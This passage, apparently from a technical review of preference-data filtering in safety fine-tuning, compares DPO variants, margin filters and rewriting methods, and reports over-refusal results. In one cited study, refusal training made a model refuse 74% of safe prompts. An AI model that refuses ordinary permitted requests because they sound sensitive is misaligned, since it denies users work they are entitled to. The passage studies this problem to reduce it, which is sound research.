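An edit based on ten words did about as well as DPO on 24,576 pairs. Most of the toxicity results in this section come from tests that a model can pass by moving away from swear words. Such tests are unlikely to show whether the model would learn anything extra from pairs with subtle differences.

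### Borderline prompts and over-refusal

A borderline prompt, meaning a request close to the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, doesn't necessarily produce a borderline pair. If a user asks for a message that frightens one group of voters into staying at home, a good safety judge would give a refusal a harm score near 0 and the message a high score. The pair would easily pass a margin filter, even though other election questions are harmless.

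The filter treats harmless borderline prompts differently. If a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, the better response gives the command and the worse one refuses. Neither is harmful, so their harm scores are nearly equal and the filter drops the pair. A margin based on harm scores therefore tends to keep examples that reward refusal and discard those that penalise excessive refusal. Lim and colleagues' Singlish models showed how serious a lack of harmless prompts can be, and more recent tests near the refusal boundary suggest the same.

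López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach the language model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, so their data contained no preference pairs. For each harmful prompt, they instructed the model to refuse and checked the response with WildGuard, a classifier that recognises refusals. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. Discarding these prompts would remove what may be the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal.

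Training on this more complete set of refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also raised the refusal rate for safe prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%, so recovering the difficult harmful prompts did not prevent over-refusal.

Other comparisons suggest that harmless examples matter more. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts to the training data, with answers from an outside source or from Qwen3-8B itself. They also compared dropping the failed harmful prompts with giving each of them a generic refusal. These are the refusal rates on XSTest's 250 safe prompts:

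| Treatment of the failed harmful prompts | Outside answers to harmless prompts | The model's own answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Given a generic refusal | 25.2% | 4.4% |

Dropping the failed prompts did not consistently increase over-refusal. It fell with outside answers and rose by only two of the 250 prompts with the model's own answers. The source of the harmless answers had a larger effect on over-refusal, although the model's own answers also led to slightly more unsafe responses on other benchmarks. López-Ávila and colleagues based their method on ThinkSafe, which also filters its refusals with a classifier and had a reported over-refusal rate of only 1.2%.

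They then added harmless prompts from very close to the boundary. For each of about 5,000 harmful political prompts, a generator wrote a harmless request on the same topic. (These are pairs of prompts, not preference pairs.) The table shows the effect on 1,539 new prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Refused without boundary examples | Refused with boundary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, near the boundary | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
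| Harmful, near the boundary | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The model made 443 fewer mistaken refusals but missed 64 more harmful requests. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed requests are. The training sets also differed in size, so some of the drop in mistaken refusals may come from having more harmless examples of any kind.

López-Ávila and colleagues don't establish whether dropping hard examples leaves subtle harms unaddressed, which would require a separate test on the kinds of harmful prompt their pipeline dropped. They also don't claim that any of their methods for recovering those prompts produced the best final model. All their results come from one topic and mostly one model, with a single random seed.

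Standard benchmarks may also miss some of the damage near the boundary. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that tests such as XSTest score each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether it accepts a request in one wording and refuses it in another. The paper instead tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent. Such tests would suit models trained on filtered data, because a model that has seen only clear cases could have an acceptable average refusal rate and still respond inconsistently to small changes in wording.

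### Transfer to other languages and kinds of harm

A model may not learn a behaviour even when the chosen and rejected responses contrast starkly. In an informal online comment, Oliver Daniels, a doctoral student, described trying to make Qwen3 models talk like pirates by using DPO with pirate speech in the chosen responses and normal speech in the rejected ones. The trained models generally didn't use pirate speech on new prompts. When he added an instruction to play a fictional character in both training and testing, the model talked like a pirate in about 60% of new responses, though he seems to have used a larger model for this run.

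Daniels suggests that DPO can bring out a preferred behaviour only if it is already fairly likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a pair is close to zero once training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $10^{17}$, so if a pirate answer started out $10^{30}$ times less likely than a normal one, the model would still almost never give it. Reducing toxicity is usually easier because the preferred behaviour is ordinary text, which the model already produces often.

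Li, Yong and Bach reported in 2024 that preference tuning against toxicity generalises across languages, and Arif and colleagues used the detoxified models from that work. They list 24,576 training examples for the detoxified Llama-2, exactly the number of pairs that Lee and colleagues created from English Wikipedia sentences, so the model probably learned from those pairs. If so, English pairs with a strong built-in contrast were enough for the effect to carry over to other languages. The result doesn't show whether borderline pairs would improve or weaken this transfer.

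Transfer from one kind of harm to another is less consistent. In Arif and colleagues' experiment on combining patches, the toxicity patch did not reduce gender bias. Llama-2's explicit bias score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 and its implicit score from 0.63 to 0.69. The gender-bias patch appeared to eliminate toxicity, but it made the text highly repetitive, so Arif and colleagues don't count this as real transfer.

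Refusals seem to spread much more easily. In the political experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the harmful training prompts were all about politics. But the model also refused 74% of safe prompts, so it may have learned to refuse almost anything that sounded sensitive. Arif and colleagues reported that their refusal patches reduced the success of three jailbreak methods from 100% to 0%, but a model that refused every request would get the same score.

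None of these studies tests whether training on clear contrasts is enough for implicit toxicity, such as polite prejudice. Research on models' internal features gives some reason to think it might be. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models fine-tuned on incorrect advice and found that this training activates an internal feature associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening the feature in the original model made it better at predicting incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly all the sets of correct advice. The model therefore seems to represent bad advice and open toxicity in related ways, so suppressing one might also affect the other. However, the study trained models on bad advice and found an effect on toxicity, which is the opposite direction.

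Other evidence suggests that toxicity has several partly separate forms inside a model. Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic value vectors into three main directions and found that each was linked to different toxic words. Most of the model's value vectors did not line up consistently with all three, so the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction and increase it along another. Training against open abuse could therefore leave other forms of toxicity unchanged or strengthen them.

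A model may also need to see subtle toxicity to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Models that had seen more of this text were easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. The evaluation used ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups that includes many prejudiced statements without slurs. The paper suggests that exposure gives the model a clearer internal concept of toxicity. Its experiments concern pre-training, not preference pairs, so they don't show that a safety pipeline should keep its borderline pairs, but they do give a reason to test directly how removing subtle examples affects a model.

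## Experiments that keep borderline pairs but train on them differently

Pang and colleagues argue that borderline pairs contain useful information and that the DPO loss causes the damage. One way to test this is to keep the pairs and change the loss. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly on general instruction data.

### MixDPO

Pang and colleagues call their method MixDPO. It has three steps:

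1. Sort the pairs by rating gap, from widest to narrowest.
2. Train with DPO, in that order, on the pairs with a gap of at least $\tau$.
3. Train on the remaining pairs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using only the chosen response.

For a chosen response of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}),$$

which falls as the model gives each token a higher probability. The rejected response plays no part, so this stage avoids likelihood displacement. It also makes label flips cheaper. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the slightly worse one does little harm, and nothing pushes the better one down.

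Using their default threshold of 0.5 on UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks with judge models:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
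| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

The MixDPO paper describes the gains as consistent, although Llama did worse on Arena-Hard. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of treating borderline pairs differently, because MixDPO also changes the order of the data and another team trained the DPO models.

In a separate, more informative experiment, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the sorted large-gap pairs, then either stopped, continued with DPO on the small-gap pairs or switched to SFT on them. Switching to SFT gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, without much loss in the raw win rate, so discarding the small-gap pairs wasn't the best option here. Pang and colleagues say that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers, but a short round of SFT might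 do that whichever pairs supplied the responses. No run tested this by finishing with SFT on chosen responses from large-gap pairs.

One of their robustness tests partly fills this gap. They swapped the hardest 10% of pairs with the next hardest 10%, using DPO on the hardest and SFT on the next hardest. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%, slightly below ordinary DPO, though the raw rate stayed at 30.31%. So it matters which pairs get which loss, but the test doesn't show whether the drop came from using DPO on the hardest pairs or SFT on the easier ones.

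The results are also very sensitive to the threshold:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Pairs trained with SFT | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

At a threshold of 1.5, the length-controlled rate was back to its level before preference training (3.73%), and the raw rate was well below its own earlier level (10.19%). SFT on every chosen response in the dataset did worse, with a length-controlled rate of 0.27%. Pang and colleagues explain that UltraFeedback's chosen responses only had to beat an alternative, which doesn't make them good examples to imitate. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss for all pairs didn't help either (4.25%). Imitation seems to work only when it is limited to a small number of the closest pairs.

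It's less clear how much the method depends on the scorer. When Pang and colleagues replaced the ratings with a reward model's score gaps, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled rate was 7.05%, but they also used a ten times lower learning rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reward scores and GPT-4o-mini ratings gave similar rates of 29.0% and 29.5%, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

### SFT when the chosen response is harmful

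In safety data, a small score gap can mean that both responses are harmful. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.86 for toxicity and the rejected one 0.94. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so its effects on what they have in common largely cancel. SFT trains only on the chosen response, so nothing cancels and the model learns to write text that scores 0.86.

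Kumar and colleagues found that both responses were unsafe in 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. If a judge scores safe responses 0 and unsafe ones 1, all these pairs have a score gap of 0, and MixDPO would train the model to imitate about 35,600 unsafe responses. Applying a winner threshold before the SFT stage would prevent this.

The threshold wouldn't help with the invented pair about heart medicine, where the safe and the dangerous advice both scored almost zero. A tiny scoring error would reverse the labels, and SFT would then teach the model to recommend stopping the medicine.

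Even with correct labels, SFT uses only part of the information in a pair. In the invented landlord example, it would raise the probability of the fair answer but wouldn't specifically lower that of the prejudiced one. It might raise both, since they share a subject and a polite tone. Pang and colleagues didn't test MixDPO on safety data, so the size of these problems is unknown.

### Reversing flips and neutralising ties

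During training, *PLC-DPO* keeps a pair's label, reverses it or treats the pair as a tie, depending on the implicit reward gap $u$. A pair is therefore ambiguous if the model being trained doesn't clearly separate the two responses, regardless of an external classifier's scores.

The method first calculates $z$, the number of standard deviations by which $u$ lies above its recent average. It then turns $z$ into three weights that add up to 1. A high $z$ increases $q_{\text{clean}}$, a low $z$ increases $q_{\text{flip}}$ and a value near zero favours $q_{\text{tie}}$. The corrected loss is

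$$-q_{\text{clean}}\log\sigma(u)-q_{\text{flip}}\log\sigma(-u)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|u|}\big).$$

The clean term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the flip term is the same loss with the labels swapped. The tie term is smallest at $u=0$, so minimizing it pulls the two implicit rewards together. Training begins with ordinary DPO and later mixes in the corrected loss, mainly for pairs where one weight dominates.

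The paper covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. As judged by a reward model, models trained with PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO models, and the next best method won 55.5%. The advantage almost disappeared on two relatively clean datasets, where PLC-DPO won 50.6% and 50.2%. In another test, exact ties replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs, and PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%.

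The tie term seems to contribute little. For a 1.5B Qwen model, the average win rate on four benchmarks was 59.0% with the full method, 57.6% without the tie term and 51.6% without the flip term. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reversing labels, which is the wrong treatment for most borderline pairs. When a model trained on the original data was given exact ties, the average tie weight was 0.09 and the clean weight was 0.71.

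Reversing labels could be dangerous when the harm is subtle. Because $z$ is relative to the average gap, a correctly labelled pair can look mislabelled. If the average gap is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a gap of 1.5 has a $z$ of −1.5, which shifts weight towards reversing its label. A rare kind of harm that the model learns slowly could produce many such pairs.

The paper checks the flip weights against an independent reward model. On 8,000 pairs, the weights predicted where that model's rankings differed from the dataset labels with an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, those were general instruction pairs, and a reward model may miss the same subtle harm.

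### A separate β for each pair

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, give each pair its own $\beta$. Language models estimate the size $g$ of the difference between the responses and their confidence $c$ that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The formula is

$$\beta_i = 0.03+0.27\,g\,c.$$

By default, three annotator models each answer under three sets of instructions, and the method combines the results. The annotators also record whether a difference mainly concerns safety, facts, style or something else, but the formula doesn't use this label, so a safety failure and a stylistic flaw with the same $g$ and $c$ get the same $\beta_i$.

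He and colleagues treat a low $\beta_i$ as a cautious setting. At the start of training this is true, since the gradient weight is $\beta_i/2$, or 0.015 for the most doubtful pair and 0.15 for the clearest. But $\beta_i$ also determines when the push fades. If training has changed the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $\Delta$, the weight is $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i\Delta)$:

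| Change in log-odds, $\Delta$ | Weight at $\beta_i=0.03$ | Weight at $\beta_i=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 10.4 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.000002 |

Beyond a change of about 10.4, the doubtful pair gets the stronger push. For two responses of 100 tokens each, that is only about a 5% change in each token's probability, so a low $\beta_i$ is gentler only if training stops early. He and colleagues prove that fixed weights on the loss can't reproduce the effect of separate $\beta_i$ values, because a weight makes the push weaker throughout without changing how soon it fades.

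They trained four models on UltraFeedback and compared the method with DPO, using the best of three values of $\beta$, and with random $\beta_i$ values. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Model | DPO, best $\beta$ | Random $\beta_i$ | All annotators combined | Best annotator set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
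| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The combined annotations beat random values each time, so they contain useful information, although they never beat DPO with a single well-chosen $\beta$. The best set-up did beat it for two models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but He and colleagues had picked that set-up from many candidates by its score on this same benchmark.

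### Margins inside the loss

When Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, it had annotators rate how strongly they preferred a response and set larger margins for stronger preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these margins improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different responses.

Chittepu and colleagues point out that people often agree on which response is better but rate the difference inconsistently. Their alternative is to ask which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The implicit reward gap of the weaker pair then sets the margin for the stronger one:

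$$-\log\sigma\big(u_{\text{strong}}-\text{clip}(u_{\text{weak}})\big).$$

Clipping keeps the margin between zero and a chosen maximum. A slowly updated copy of the model calculates the margin, and the loss treats it as a fixed number, so the comparison trains the model only on the stronger pair.

How often a borderline pair contributes to training depends on how the developer chooses the comparisons. If they are random, a pair at the 5th percentile of preference strength is the stronger one in only 5% of its comparisons, and in the rest it supplies a margin for another pair. Random comparisons therefore work as a soft margin filter. Chittepu and colleagues also tried comparing every pair with two weaker ones, which represents weak and strong preferences equally.

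They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, using its scores to decide which preference was stronger. Ranking accuracy in the table is the share of new UltraFeedback pairs that a model's implicit rewards put in the right order:

| Training | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% | 71.5% |
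| DPO loss multiplied by score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% | 75.5% |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% | 75.7% |
| Comparisons, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% | 81.3% |
| Comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% | 81.9% |

Equal representation made the model much better at ranking close pairs but worse at ranking clear ones, and its answers were weaker than those of a model trained on random comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to noisy weak preferences. Multiplying the loss by the score gap, the simplest way to give borderline pairs less influence, barely improved the answers.

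The safety scores look promising, but they measure only how well a model recognises safe responses, and the gain did not appear in a more realistic test where GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for 5,000 pairs. Safety accuracy in that test was 62.5% with random comparisons and 64.1% with ordinary DPO, although the win rate against DPO was still 62.2%.

### Creating a clear contrast by rewriting

A pipeline can also create the needed difference between the two responses in a pair by rewriting one of them. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) have the model correct its own toxic text. The model first writes freely and marks expressions as toxic, and the most frequent ones form a word list. It then continues prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly implicit prejudice. Whenever it produces a listed word, it checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites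 it. The original becomes the rejected response, the rewrite becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The method sets no margin, but it reliably produces chosen responses with low scores. With 20,000 prompts, at most 0.02% of the rewrites scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, so nearly all would pass a winner threshold. The score gap can still be small. If a prejudiced sentence scores 0.20, the gap cannexceed 0.20, but the method keeps the pair because it relies on the model's own judgement.

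Zhang, Jiang and Zou compared their pairs with ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human-edited versions. The table shows the share of toxic responses to 4,000 ToxiGen prompts:

| Model | Before training | ParaDetox | Own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
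| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% |

This comparison favours the new method because its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test. A fairer comparison used the same 6,000 prompts for the new method and for CMD, which masks toxic phrases and has another language model rewrite them. Llama-3.2-3B's toxic rate fell from 26.8% to 11.4% with its own rewrites and to 14.4% with CMD. Neither comparison shows whether rewriting works better than sampling several responses and applying a margin.

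The model checks only responses that contain a listed word, so it may miss dangerous advice that is politely phrased. Likelihood displacement could also be a greater risk than with unrelated responses, because a rewrite keeps much of the original's meaning. But the same model writes both versions, so it can't reduce the loss just by learning to recognise which model wrote each one.

### One borderline pair under each treatment

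Suppose a user asks whether to hire a 61-year-old applicant. The chosen response recommends judging her by her experience and scores 0.04. The rejected response says kindly that people her age seldom keep up, and scores 0.12. The scores differ by 0.08, so the earlier formula for random errors, with $s=0.1$, gives a flip rate of 29%.

The table shows what each treatment trains the model to do, assuming $\beta=0.1$ and a chosen response of 20 tokens. The numbers are the weights on the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, first at the start of training and then once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected response's by 1.

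| Treatment | Training effect | Weight at $u=0$ | Weight at $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Separate the responses | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Discarding | None | 0 | 0 |
| MixDPO | Imitate the chosen response | 0.050, chosen only | 0.050, chosen only |
| Tie loss | Make the implicit rewards equal | 0 | 0.073, reducing the gap |
| DPO loss multiplied by score gap | Separate the responses gently | 0.004 | 0.002 |

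The tie loss is the worst treatment for this pair. If the model has learned from other data to avoid prejudice about age, the tie loss works against that training, while discarding the pair leaves it unchanged. MixDPO trains the model to prefer the fair answer, but if the scores had been reversed, it would train the model to prefer the prejudiced one with the same weight. The reduced-weight loss would then also favor the prejudiced answer, but with less than a tenth of that weight.

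The ranking changes for the invented pair of film reviews, which had a similar gap of 0.06. Its responses differ so little that the tie loss would be reasonable. The two cases can't be distinguished by score gap alone, so changing the loss doesn't solve the whole problem, though separate annotations might. If He and colleagues' annotators gave the hiring pair a size of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, its $\beta_i$ would be 0.20. If they gave the film pair a size of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.5, its $\beta_i$ would be 0.04.

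### Costs and safety tests

MixDPO's main drawback is that its threshold needs tuning, because the wrong value can make the model worse than ordinary DPO does. PLC-DPO has more settings but is less sensitive to them. The PLC-DPO paper reports 24 retraining runs that varied six settings one at a time, and every resulting model beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. PLC-DPO and DPO took almost the same time to run, at 377 and 378 seconds for 110 steps.

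Per-pair $\beta$ values are the most expensive to prepare. Annotating each of 59,960 pairs nine times takes about 540,000 requests to commercial models, whereas the sweep that per-pair values replace takes three training runs. But the annotations can be reused, so the cost per model falls if a developer trains many models on the same data.

| Source | Extra work | Main choices | Closest test of safety |
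|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | None if ratings exist | Threshold, learning rate | None |
| *PLC-DPO* | Almost none | Strength and timing of corrections | Win rates on HH-RLHF |
| He and colleagues | Nine annotations per pair | Range of $\beta$, annotators, instructions | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | About two comparisons per pair, extra model calculations | Sampling of comparisons, maximum margin | Recognising safe responses |
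| Zhang, Jiang and Zou | Checking and rewriting text | Length of word list | Toxic rate on ToxiGen |

HH-RLHF includes conversations about harmful requests, but the PLC-DPO experiments used a general reward model to pick the better answer and didn't report how many answers were harmful. Of these five studies, only the rewriting study both trained on toxicity data and measured how often the model wrote toxic text. That study replaces borderline pairs with new ones, so the methods that keep them haven't been tested on that measure.
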